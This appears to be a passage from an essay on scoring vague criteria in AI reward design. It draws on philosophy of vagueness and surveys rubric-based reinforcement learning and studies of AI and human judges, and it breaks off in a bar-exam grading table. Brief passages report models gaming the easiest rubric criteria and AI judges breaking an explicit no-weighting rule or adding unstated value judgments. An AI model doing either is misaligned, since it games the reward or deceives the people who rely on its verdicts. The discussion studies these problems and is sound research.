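The coffee drinker also shows why merging vagueness and ignorance can be a mistake. Suppose a closed cup is equally likely to contain coffee or tea, and an open cup contains an even mixture of the two. If the mixture is coffee to degree 0.5, Smith's formula gives 0.5 as the degree of belief that each cup contains coffee. But the coffee drinker might pay half price for the closed cup and nothing for the mixture. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) argues for the general point with an example of two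 rational people who have identical preferences and the same merged degree of belief but make different decisions. A grader that reports only 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether success is uncertain or borderline, which the person using the outcome may need to know.

### Cases where the average is wrong on every sharpening

Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, gives a different reason to distrust averages. He works out the consequences of a view that combines sharpenings with ordinary logic. On this view, every statement is true or false and one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which one. Unlike epistemicism, this view does not attribute the indeterminacy to ignorance.

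In his main example, a bag contains a colored patch that is equally likely to be a clear red or a shade on the border of red, and "red" has only two sharpenings. On the lenient one, the borderline shade is red, so the right credence that the patch is red is 1. On the strict one, that shade is not red, so the right credence is 0.5.

If the borderline shade is red to degree 0.5, Smith's formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An epistemicist who thinks the two sharpenings are equally likely to be correct also gets 0.75. But on the view Williams develops, 0.75 is definitely wrong, because it is wrong on both sharpenings. Likewise, among buyers who want red things, one may pay the full price of a red patch and another only half. One of them is acting correctly, though it is indeterminate which, and a buyer who pays three quarters is definitely making a mistake.

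This reasoning assumes that an option is wrong overall if it is wrong on every sharpening. Williams uses a well-known puzzle to show that the corresponding rule fails for ordinary ignorance. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. Wherever the miners are, doing nothing is worse than blocking the right shaft. But doing nothing is clearly right for someone who doesn't know where they are, since at even odds blocking a shaft drowns five miners on average.

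The case against 0.75 therefore depends on a real difference between vagueness and ignorance, which epistemicists deny. The rule also has an awkward consequence if the future is indeterminate and not just unknown, as some philosophers hold. It would then forbid the safe option of doing nothing when the miners have yet to enter a shaft. Williams blames this result on the idea of an indeterminate future, but a critic could equally blame the rule.

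A summary that everyone knows is 230 words long either meets or misses the criterion on each sharpening of "about 200 words". Under the rule, a reward that tracks success should therefore be 1 or 0 on each sharpening. A reward of 0.5 is wrong on all of them, so it is definitely wrong on this view, although a degree theorist would call it exactly right.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, accepts similar conclusions where much more is at stake. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and none is best if the patient is dead. If the doctors simply didn't know which was true, a cheap, mediocre treatment would often be a sensible hedge. But when the matter is indeterminate, his model rules that treatment out because it is not the best choice on either sharpening. Many people will find that hard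 to accept, and it may count against the model.

### Arbitrary but consistent choices

A grader who accepts this argument still has to score the summary. Williams considers two rules for such decisions. Under Caprice, a person may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening. Under Randomize, the person chooses at random, and the probability of each action equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Half of the fifty limits from 205 to 254 words allow a 230-word summary, so under Randomize the grader would pass it with probability one half and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.

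If the grader made a new random choice for each summary, it could pass one of 230 words and then fail one of 225, though no word limit allows both verdicts. Williams uses an example to show how such inconsistency can lose money. A purely selfish man is about to enter a machine that leaves it indeterminate whether the person who comes out is the person who went in. Before entering, he can invest $100 that will bring thousands to whoever comes out. Investing is best if he will be that person, and otherwise he should spend the money on a party. After he invests, the broker offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Accepting is best if he will not be that person. But if he invests and then cancels, he loses $50 for nothing, whoever comes out.

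Williams's solution is a kind of scoreboard that lists the sharpenings not yet ruled out. After each decision, the person removes every sharpening on which that decision was wrong, and makes later choices only from the rest. If a grader passes the 230-word summary, the limits from 205 to 229 drop out, so a 225-word summary must also pass. The chance that a 240-word summary passes rises from 30%, since 15 of the original fifty limits admit it, to 60%, since those 15 are among the 25 that remain. If the grader instead fails the 230-word summary, the 240-word one must fail too.

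The overall chances are the same as if the grader had drawn one limit at random at the start and kept to it. Drawing the limit in advance is simpler for an automatic grader, and no summary's score then depends on which ones came before. A 230-word summary would earn 0.5 on average across many training runs with separate draws, but within a single run it would always earn 1 or always earn 0, so the policy would be training against a sharp limit.

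Williams distinguishes between choosing at random and letting a coin decide. His model permits a random choice but can forbid the coin, because on each sharpening the coin has a lower expected value than the best action. He calls this preference for deciding in person intriguing and puzzling. The distinction is hard to apply to automatic graders, since it is unclear what the difference would be for a program that draws a random number.

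### Deciding how to treat a borderline case

Both the fractional scores and the random choices start from the question of whether the summary is about 200 words long. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane argues that uncertainty about a borderline case is indecision about what to do. He imagines a new worker at a plant where large apples go to supermarkets and the rest become juice. The worker can see each apple's size from a millimeter grid on the conveyor belt. When the supervisor points to an 84-millimeter apple and calls it large, the worker learns nothing about its size. In MacFarlane's view, the supervisor is proposing a shared plan to count apples of that size and above as large. The plan may leave smaller apples undecided, and no hidden fact determines whether they are large.

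On this account, a sharp line may be a bad plan, but it isn't a mistake about the meaning of "large". MacFarlane thinks the supervisor could sensibly call the 84-millimeter apple large and an 83-millimeter one medium if every apple needs a crate and the workers can measure reliably. A college admissions office has reasons to wait before drawing a line, since it may want between 90 and 100 students and can see where there is a natural gap in quality only after reading all the applications.

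Reward design is like the apple plant in that every outcome needs a score and a grader may apply the same rule thousands of times. But the analogy doesn't settle whether the score should drop at a sharp limit or decline gradually. MacFarlane doubts that speakers could share a fuzzy boundary, since they would have to agree on a whole curve rather than a single point. A developer can make grading consistent by writing the curve into the grader, but the person who asked for "about 200 words" may have had no such curve in mind.

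In *Vagueness as Indecision*, a commentary on MacFarlane's view, Williams distinguishes being a certain way from being worth treating that way. For example, a meringue recipe tells the cook to whip egg whites until they just form stiff peaks and then add sugar. It would be perverse to worry about whether the peaks are *really* just stiff. The cook should add the sugar when doing so will produce good meringues.

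People can also treat something as red, or as large, to a degree. A shopper who pays a pound for a red apple and 95 pence for a borderline one is treating the borderline apple almost as a red one. Williams calls this general policy "practical scaling", and graded credit is an example. The alternatives are to count a borderline case as neither red nor not red, to count it as both, or to follow whatever convention a workplace has adopted.

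Williams expects local conventions to be enough when little is at stake, as with apples or paint. They are not enough when the classification has serious consequences. For example, an old man may go to prison if we count him as the same person as a young war criminal, and local custom does not settle whether that is right. A grader can adopt a house rule for the length of a summary. But if the task is to list a drug's "serious" side effects, a rule that excludes a borderline one could harm a patient, so the rule needs a better justification than convenience.

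### From degree of success to value

If the question is how to treat a borderline outcome, the answer depends on what the outcome is for. We can represent this with a value function. Let $d$ be the degree to which an outcome meets a criterion, and let $v(d)$ be what it is worth to the person who set the task, as a share of the value of full success. Then $v(1) = 1$, and usually $v(0) = 0$. A grader who knows $d$ and wants to pay what the outcome is worth pays $v(d)$. A grader who is unsure of $d$ averages over the possibilities:

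$$\text{reward} = P(d_1)\,v(d_1) + \dots + P(d_n)\,v(d_n)$$

With $v(d) = d$, this is Smith's formula, so setting the reward equal to the expected degree of truth is correct when value is proportional to truth. For the coffee drinker, $v(0.5) = 0$, so the closed cup is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the open mixture is worth 0. Smith's formula gives 0.5 for both.

The patch in the bag is worth $0.5 + 0.5\,v(0.5)$ to a collector of red things, where a red patch is worth 1 and a borderline patch is worth $v(0.5)$. This equals 0.75 only if a borderline patch is worth half as much as a red one. Williams allows only two prices for the bag, 1 if a borderline patch is worth as much as a red one and 0.5 if it is worth nothing. The collector can also settle on a price in between without deciding whether the shade is red, for instance if a borderline patch would still look fairly good in the collection.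 This does not refute Williams, since he assumes that the buyer cares only about whether the patch is red.

Three tasks show how much the shape of $v$ can vary. All three have clear criteria, and $d$ is the share of the work done correctly, but the same shapes can apply to vague criteria.

| Task | Shape | $v(0.5)$ | $v(0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a password | Step: 0 unless $d = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
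| Cover a report's findings | Line: $v(d) = d$ | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Write a program that compiles | Curve: $v(d) = d^3$ | 0.13 | 0.51 |

A password with eight of its ten characters right does not open the account, so its value is 0 and rises to 1 only when all ten are right. If the user can try out the missing characters, a partly correct password has some value. The value of a summary of five findings rises in equal steps with each finding included if the findings are equally important and each is useful without the others. If one finding matters more than the other four together, a summary that omits it should lose more than a fifth of the reward.

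The program is for a user who can repair code, and it does not run until someone fixes every error that stops it from compiling. A draft with one missing bracket is still worth a lot because the repair takes a minute, but a draft that is half wrong may save hardly any time over starting again. The cube only illustrates a value that rises slowly at first and quickly near the end. For a user who cannot program, the draft is like the password, with no value unless it is entirely correct.

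A vague criterion can likewise have different value functions for different users. The 230-word summary doesn't fit in an editor's 220-word newsletter column, so $v(0.5)$ is 0 unless someone cuts it. Someone who reads it on a phone loses a few seconds, so $v(0.5)$ may be 0.95 or higher. The function also need not increase everywhere. A person who prefers coffee to tea but likes both may value a cup of tea more than any mixture of the two.

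The numbers in a value function can be as uncertain as degrees of truth, but they are easier to investigate. A developer can ask the editor how often a 230-word text is usable, or measure how long programmers take to repair drafts with different numbers of errors. FrontierCode already combines two of the shapes, with its blockers acting as a step and its weighted items as a line above it.

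## Combining several partly met criteria into one score

Most specifications have more than one criterion. Suppose the client wants an informal summary of about 200 words. The 230-word summary meets the length criterion to degree 0.5, and its tone is on the border between formal and informal, so a grader gives the tone criterion 0.5 too. The grader must then combine the two scores into one.

With only the length to judge, a degree theorist, an epistemicist and a supervaluationist could all arrive at 0.5. With two criteria, the score depends on how the grader combines them:

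| Way of combining 0.5 and 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy minimum | 0.5 |
| Probability of both, if independent | 0.25 |
| Probability of both, if fully dependent | 0.5 |
| Probability of both, if incompatible | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 |

In standard fuzzy logic, an "and" statement is as true as its less true part, so the grader takes the lower score. The probability of meeting both criteria also depends on how they are linked. If the hidden limit for "about 200 words" is independent of the hidden limit for "informal", the grader multiplies the two probabilities. If the second criterion were "roughly 200 words", the summary would meet both or neither, and the probability would stay at 0.5. If meeting one criterion ruled out meeting the other, the probability would be 0.

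Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, represents the probabilities of two statements as the lengths of two matches in a matchbox of length 1. The overlap between the matches is the probability that both statements are true. Matches of length 0.9 and 0.8 must overlap by at least 0.7 and can overlap by at most 0.8. Two matches of length 0.5 can lie end to end or side by side, so their overlap can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

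The fuzzy minimum is always the top of this range. It equals the probability of meeting every criterion if the criteria are met together as often as possible, for instance if any reader lenient enough to accept the tone would also accept the length.

The mean equals the minimum here only by coincidence. If the summary were exactly 200 words long but clearly formal, the mean would still be 0.5, while the minimum and the probability of meeting both criteria would be 0. The mean measures how well the summary meets the criteria on average, not how well it meets all of them together.

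### Red, pink and small

Fine objected in 1975 to any fixed rule for combining intermediate values. He imagined a blob on the border of pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colors exclude each other, while "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as undecided as "the blob is pink", because it only repeats it.

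Two degrees of 0.5 should combine to 0 for "pink and red" and to 0.5 for the repetition, but no rule that uses only the two numbers can do both. Taking the minimum gives 0.5 each time, which is wrong for "pink and red", and any rule that gives 0 for "pink and red" also gives 0 for the repetition. "Or" has the same problem. Every shade in that range is pink or red, so "the blob is pink or red" is true, but fuzzy logic takes the maximum of the two values and gives it 0.5.

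If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is undecided. Fine explains the difference by pointing out that some available sharpenings make the blob both pink and small, but none makes it both pink and red.

### Degrees that behave like probabilities

Edgington's own theory of vagueness keeps the degrees but gives up the fixed rules. She calls the degrees verities, and describes them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, sets out how they combine:

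$$\text{verity}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{verity}(A) \times \text{verity}(B \text{ given } A)$$

The last term is the value $B$ would have if we decided to count $A$ as definitely true. If we decide that the blob is red, "the blob is pink" drops to 0, so "red and pink" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. If we decide that it is pink, "the blob is small" stays at 0.5, so "pink and small" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The formula also accounts for the order of borderline cases. On the illustrative scale, "about 200 words" is true of a 230-word summary to degree 0.5 and of a 240-word summary to degree 0.3. If we count the longer summary as about 200 words, we must count the shorter one too, so the verity that both qualify is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the verity that only the longer one qualifies is 0. The fuzzy rules give both combinations 0.3, because they take the minimum of the two degrees and "the shorter one does not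 qualify" also has degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not explain why closeness to clear truth (verity) should follow the laws of probability. They suggest that verities come from how our concepts relate to one another in a spatial model, and argue that such verities would plausibly have the structure of probabilities.

Keefe rejects Edgington's explanation of the sorites, which, like those of other degree theorists, relies on small shortfalls that add up over many steps. On Edgington's theory, the general premise that one more word never makes the difference has a verity of 0, so being nearly true can't be why people find it just as convincing as the single steps. Keefe concludes that how strongly we are inclined to believe a complex statement can be a bad guide to its verity, even when we judge the simple statements roughly correctly. If she is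 right, a grader who judges each criterion well could still be far off when asked for an overall impression of whether a response meets all of them.

### Partial belief that does not multiply

Multiplying scores may be wrong for vague criteria. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer distinguishes ordinary partial belief, such as being fairly sure that it will rain, from "vagueness-related partial belief", the ambivalence people feel about a borderline case even when they know all the relevant facts. He holds that the two kinds combine differently.

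MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, uses two coins to explain the contrast. If both are fair, someone should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, 0.5 that the second will land tails, and 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old. Someone who half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old does not seem irrational for also half-believing that both are true.

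Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, develops an example of Schiffer's in which the actor Tom Cruise loses his hair one strand at a time and gains a little fat with each. An observer might give a probability of 0.6 to "he weighs more than 220 pounds" and 0.6 to "he has fewer than 7,000 hairs". If these are independent, the observer should give only 0.36 to both being true. But an observer who hesitantly accepts that he is fat and that he is bald can accept "fat and bald" with the same hesitation, so these credences need not, in Wright's phrase, "multiply down". Schiffer therefore uses the minimum of the two credences for "and" and the maximum for "or", as in fuzzy logic.

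Wright notes that this would be a serious problem for epistemicists. If "fat" and "bald" have hidden limits, uncertainty about them should behave like uncertainty about pounds and hairs. If a response is borderline on ten unrelated criteria, each at 0.5, an epistemicist should put the probability that it meets them all at about 0.001, whereas Schiffer's rule gives 0.5. An epistemicist can reply that people also misjudge how likely it is that several ordinary statements are all true, so the feeling that the probability should not fall is weak evidence.

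MacFarlane points out that Schiffer's rules also have the trouble with ordered cases. If someone believes to degree 0.5 that a man is tall and to degree 0.4 that a shorter man is tall, the rules require them to believe that only the shorter man is tall exactly as strongly as they believe that both men are tall.

MacFarlane also found that Schiffer's rules fail when ignorance and vagueness mix. Schiffer divides a person's attitude to a statement into four parts, ordinary belief for and against it and vagueness-related belief for and against it, and requires them to add up to 1. In MacFarlane's example, John does not know how many hairs Frank has or how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline. For "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", Schiffer's rules give the four parts as 0.06, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.21, which add up to 0.97. A grader who has only estimated the length of a borderline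 summary faces the same mix of ignorance and vagueness. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between the two kinds of belief compelling, but thinks Schiffer has only hinted at the rules.

Wright objects instead to Schiffer's attempt to define a borderline case by the kind of partial belief it can produce. If a word's vagueness causes the belief, Wright argues, then the belief is an effect of vagueness and not vagueness itself. If something else causes it, the same state of mind could arise about anything. A neurological disorder could produce it in someone thinking about tomorrow's snow, for example. This counts against the definition, but it leaves open whether credences in borderline statements should multiply.

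The minimum rule and probability are partly compatible. Lawry assigns probabilities to whole patterns that label each statement true, false or borderline. If those patterns follow a standard three-valued logic, he can characterize exactly when the minimum and maximum rules hold. With supervaluationist patterns, he recovers the rules only for some statements.

### The weighted mean in rubrics

Designers of rubric graders rarely discuss these theories. Most take a weighted mean. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in a form equivalent to

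$$r = \frac{w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_M z_M}{w_1 + \dots + w_M}$$

where $z_j$ is the score from 0 to 1 on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. When the criteria are unit tests with equal weights, this is the fraction of tests passed.

They give two reasons for scoring criteria separately. One is that a binary grader can give only two rewards, while a rubric can also reward a response for improving on one criterion while it still fails the others, which helps early in training, when most responses are imperfect. The other is that random errors partly cancel. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total error shrinks by a factor of

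$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_M)^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_M^2}$$

If a judge's errors on five criteria are independent and have equal variance, averaging the scores with equal weights cuts the error variance by a factor of 5. With weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the factor is only 81/29, or about 2.8, because the heavily weighted criterion contributes most of the error. Averaging does not remove an error that the judge makes on every criterion, such as favoring confident prose.

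The trained model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received 71.7% of the available reward on new questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks. These results are evidence that a weighted mean can work as a reward, but they don't show that it works better than other ways of combining the same scores.

Three responses to a task with five equally weighted criteria show how much the choice can matter:

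| Scores on the five criteria | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A response with slight flaws that scores 0.8 on each of five criteria has the same mean as one that scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. Giving them the same score is reasonable if the failed criterion is one of five findings in a summary, but not if it is the dose in instructions for a medicine.

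The minimum gives those two responses different scores, but it gives the first and third the same score. A policy that fixed four of its five flaws would score no higher, because the minimum rises only when the weakest criterion improves.

Multiplying the scores makes the reward depend on every criterion, but also on how finely the designer divides the task. Five criteria at 0.8 have a product of 0.33, and ten have a product of 0.11, so a designer who splits each of five criteria into two similar ones can cut the reward by two thirds for the same response. If each 0.8 is an independent 80% chance of fully meeting a criterion, and a response is useful only if it fully meets all five, then 0.33 is the correct expected value. If the chances are not independent, the probability of meeting all five can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, as Edgington's matches show.

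### Vetoes and half marks

Some rubrics combine a weighted mean with vetoes, which are criteria that cancel the other credit if the response fails them. FrontierCode's blockers work this way, as do the "pitfalls" in *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026). *V-Rubrics* trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the first three kinds earn credit in proportion to weights from 1 to 5. A pitfall describes a common mistake, such as reading a value that is not on the chart. If the judge finds this mistake in a response, the response loses its credit for both the rubric and its final answer.

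The instructions for writing these rubrics describe a response that violates an essential criterion as "functionally useless", but such a response can still earn most of the credit. Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion of weight 5, an important one of weight 3 and an optional one of weight 2. A response that fails only the essential criterion scores 5/10 on the rubric. The rubric and the final answer each count for half, so with a correct answer the total is 0.75, leaving aside a separate reward for format. To make such a response worth nothing, the designer would also have to set the total to zero whenever a response fails the essential criterion.

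Training with a reward for the final answer alone gave an average score of 66.25 on a set of general and academic benchmarks. Adding the rubric score raised the average to 67.74. The average rose further to 68.04 when the algorithm compared responses on each criterion separately and applied the resulting credit only to the part of the response leading up to the relevant sentence. Tian and colleagues did not test the rubric without the veto, so the gains do not show how much the veto contributed.

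Giving a vague criterion a veto is risky because the whole reward then depends on one borderline judgment. Half marks make that judgment less all-or-nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check criteria with a definite target, such as a time or a number. For the remaining criteria, an AI judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1, for no, partial or full credit. The judge needed training to do this reliably; its marks matched the median mark of several stronger models 77.0% of the time before training and 93.1% afterward.

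The reward is a weighted sum of the marks, but it becomes 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If length and tone were both essential, the 230-word summary of borderline informality would get 0. This rule is sometimes stricter than any of the probability rules. Two essential criteria at 0.9 give a reward of 0, but if those marks were probabilities, the probability of meeting both criteria would be at least 0.8.

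Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores on each criterion within a group of responses before applying this rule, because the original scores can barely differ between better and worse responses. For example, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. When every response in the group passes a threshold but their scores differ, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. A response can therefore get 0 because it was the weakest in a good group on two essential criteria.

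Across three training datasets, their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewards based only on checkable answers. The method changed the criteria, the judge and the way of combining scores together, so the result is evidence for the whole method, not for the two-halves rule in particular.

### Rubrics that do not determine a winner

Many rubrics list criteria without specifying how to trade them off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second recommends one way and uses at most 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria, and the rubric allows either pair to be weighted more heavily. If the two criteria the first answer meets have weights of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the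 first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin.

This choice affects which answer a policy is trained to prefer. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO would give the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, and swapping the weights would swap the advantages.

Pan and colleagues tested whether AI judges can detect when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, with five pass-or-fail criteria, including correctness, completeness and brevity. In the main test, the judges received a list showing which of two responses was better on each criterion, so they did not have to read the responses. They also received a rule that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least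 one criterion, the judge had to call the pair undetermined. The rule explicitly banned weighting the criteria, prioritizing some over others, or taking a majority vote.

Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged every pair with a clear winner or an exact tie. But they picked winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted. In 577 cases, the models chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and all of these choices followed the banned majority vote. On pass-or-fail criteria, a majority vote picks the same winner as a mean with equal weights, so the models behaved as though an unweighted mean were the default.

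Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments on lists of this kind, but it did not make up for a missing rule. When the instructions left the trade-offs open and the judge read the actual responses, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments of conflicting pairs, and in 119 of those it did not state its assumption. Picking a winner is not necessarily a mistake there, since nothing prohibited it, but a developer who reads only the verdict can't tell that the judge added its own value judgment.

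Even when the rule for combining criteria is clear, the result can depend on whose scores are used. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, using these human scores without an AI judge. When they used a person's own scores on the three criteria, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the mean of the other three people's scores, it contradicted the preference in 28.8%. Using a single other person's scores produced a similar increase, so averaging did not cause it.

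Part of the gap may exist because people adjust their criterion scores to fit an overall preference they already have. Even so, a rubric score built from other people's judgments can be calculated correctly and still often be wrong about what a particular person wants.

A designer can also set rough limits on the weights instead of choosing exact values. On another dataset, HUMAINE, which has four criteria, Pan and colleagues required every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. If three criteria favor one response and the fourth favors the other, the first response always wins, because the three weights add up to at least 0.6. If two criteria favor one response, one favors the other and the fourth is tied, the pair stays undecided, because the two weights could be 0.2 each and the opposing weight 0.4. These limits settled 756 more comparisons, 2.5% of the total. The new verdicts disagreed with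 people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs that needed no trade-off.

### Matching the rule to the task

The right way to combine scores depends on how the criteria contribute to the outcome's value and on what the scores mean:

| Rule | Suitable task | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A summary of separate findings | Strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another at a fixed rate |
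| Minimum | A set of instructions that is only as clear as its least clear step | Scores on different criteria are comparable, and only the lowest matters |
| Product | A calculation from several unchecked figures, useless if any is wrong | Each score is a probability, and the probabilities are independent |
| Veto | Advice that would be dangerous if the dose were wrong | The grader can tell reliably whether the response fails |

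If the figures in a calculation come from the same source, an error in one makes errors in the others more likely, so the grader needs to use conditional probabilities rather than multiply the probabilities as if the errors were independent. If two criteria in a weighted mean describe nearly the same feature, that feature counts twice. Models can also game the criteria that are easiest to satisfy in a weighted mean. A veto on a clearly checkable failure can limit this.

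A grader can use different rules for different parts of a rubric, and can convert each score into a value before combining the values. For the newsletter editor, the length limit acts as a veto, so the 230-word summary gets 0 however informal it is. For the phone reader, the summary's length is worth 0.95. If a half-informal tone is worth 0.5 to that reader and the two criteria matter equally, the summary gets the average, about 0.73.

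## How human and AI graders judge borderline items

The 0.5 for length and the 0.5 for tone have to come from a human or AI grader's judgment. A developer can ask several people a yes-or-no question and use the share who answer "yes" as the score, or ask an AI judge for a number. That share can also serve as a training target for a reward model. The method hardly matters on clear cases, but on borderline items it can change both the score and its meaning.

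### One answer or every reasonable answer

Suppose a developer asks ten people whether the 230-word summary is about 200 words long. Some may think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. The usual format, forced choice, requires them to pick one. In response-set elicitation, raters mark every answer that seems reasonable, so these people can mark both.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items that have more than one reasonable rating. Forcing raters to choose a single answer hides these items, as the example of two panels of ten raters shows. In the table, half of the raters who accept both answers are assumed to pick "yes" when they have to choose.

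| Panel | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Pick "yes" under forced choice | Mark "yes" in a response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Forced choice gives the summary 0.5 in both cases. But half of the split panel thinks the summary is definitely too long, and nobody on the undecided panel does. A developer who wants to accept any summary that at least 60% of people find acceptable should reject it if the panel is split and accept it if the panel is undecided.

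In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the same researchers break forced-choice ratings down into three components:

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters who would give each response set ("yes", "no" or both) if they worked carefully. These shares represent real differences in how raters interpret the task. The matrix $E$ contains the probabilities that a lapse of attention turns one response set into another. The matrix $F$ contains the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each answer when only one is allowed. The result, $O$, is the share of raters who pick each answer.

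Errors can also produce an even split. Suppose 60% of careful raters would accept only "yes" and 40% only "no", but 20% of the first group and 5% of the second mark the other answer by mistake. The share of "yes" answers is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that a developer cannot recover $\theta$ from forced-choice shares alone, even if raters make no errors, unless no rater would ever mark more than one answer. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Another is to collect both kinds of rating for a small sample, estimate $F$ from it, and apply the estimate to the rest. In their experiments, 200 paired ratings were enough for this to work well. The model assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and choose between reasonable answers in the same way. This is a simplification, because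 a strict rater who accepts both answers may pick "no" more often than a lenient one.

### Choosing an AI judge

Before developers replace human raters with an AI judge, they usually check how often the judge agrees with the raters. They collect several forced-choice ratings of each item, combine them into a single "gold label" (often the majority answer), and prefer the judge that matches the most labels.

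Scoring AI judges against forced-choice labels can favor the wrong judge. Suppose all ten raters accept both "yes" and "no" as answers for a borderline 230-word summary, but eight pick "no" when they have to choose because they would rather be strict. The gold label is therefore "no". One AI judge also accepts both answers but picks "yes" when it has to choose. Another accepts only "no". The second judge matches the label, even though the first shares the raters' view that both answers are acceptable.

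Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of online comments, the relevance and fluency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. The judge selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected by comparing response sets. To compare response sets, they measured the squared difference between the share of human raters who consider each answer reasonable and the share of the judge's repeated ratings that mark it as reasonable.

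The toxicity task used Civil Comments, a dataset in which raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic" and "no/unsure". A judge can be used here to decide which comments to block or to estimate how many are toxic. The first version of the study compared five models on this dataset, and the judge chosen by the usual method did 34% worse.

The experiments show that the usual method can pick a much worse judge, but two features of the toxicity test make the size of the gap uncertain. The researchers deliberately picked comments that raters often disagreed about, where the choice of method matters most. The original raters had also given only forced-choice answers, so the researchers reconstructed their response sets by assuming that a certain fraction of those who chose "no/unsure" would have marked "toxic" as reasonable.

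Single labels also make the graded model look worse than it is, as the 2024 simulation described earlier showed. Guerdan and colleagues define true performance as the share of responses that are correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the question, and propose a way to bound it without finding every acceptable answer. Suppose a model matches the gold label on 70 of 100 questions, and a developer estimates from a sample that 20 of the questions have more than one correct answer. At most 20 of the 30 mismatches can then be correct, so true performance is between 70% and 90%. If the developer also knows which 20 questions these are, and the model missed the gold label on only 8 of them, the range narrows to 70–78%.

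### A gap in the marking rules of a bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a real split panel like the hypothetical one in the table. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 essays from a mock bar exam, five on each of three questions. All worked from the question, the official grading regulation, the official answer and the candidate's essay.

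The regulation allows up to 10 points, depending on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion gets 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. Three essays on a company director's authority reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law, an exception that protects people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation does not specify how to grade this omission.

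| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

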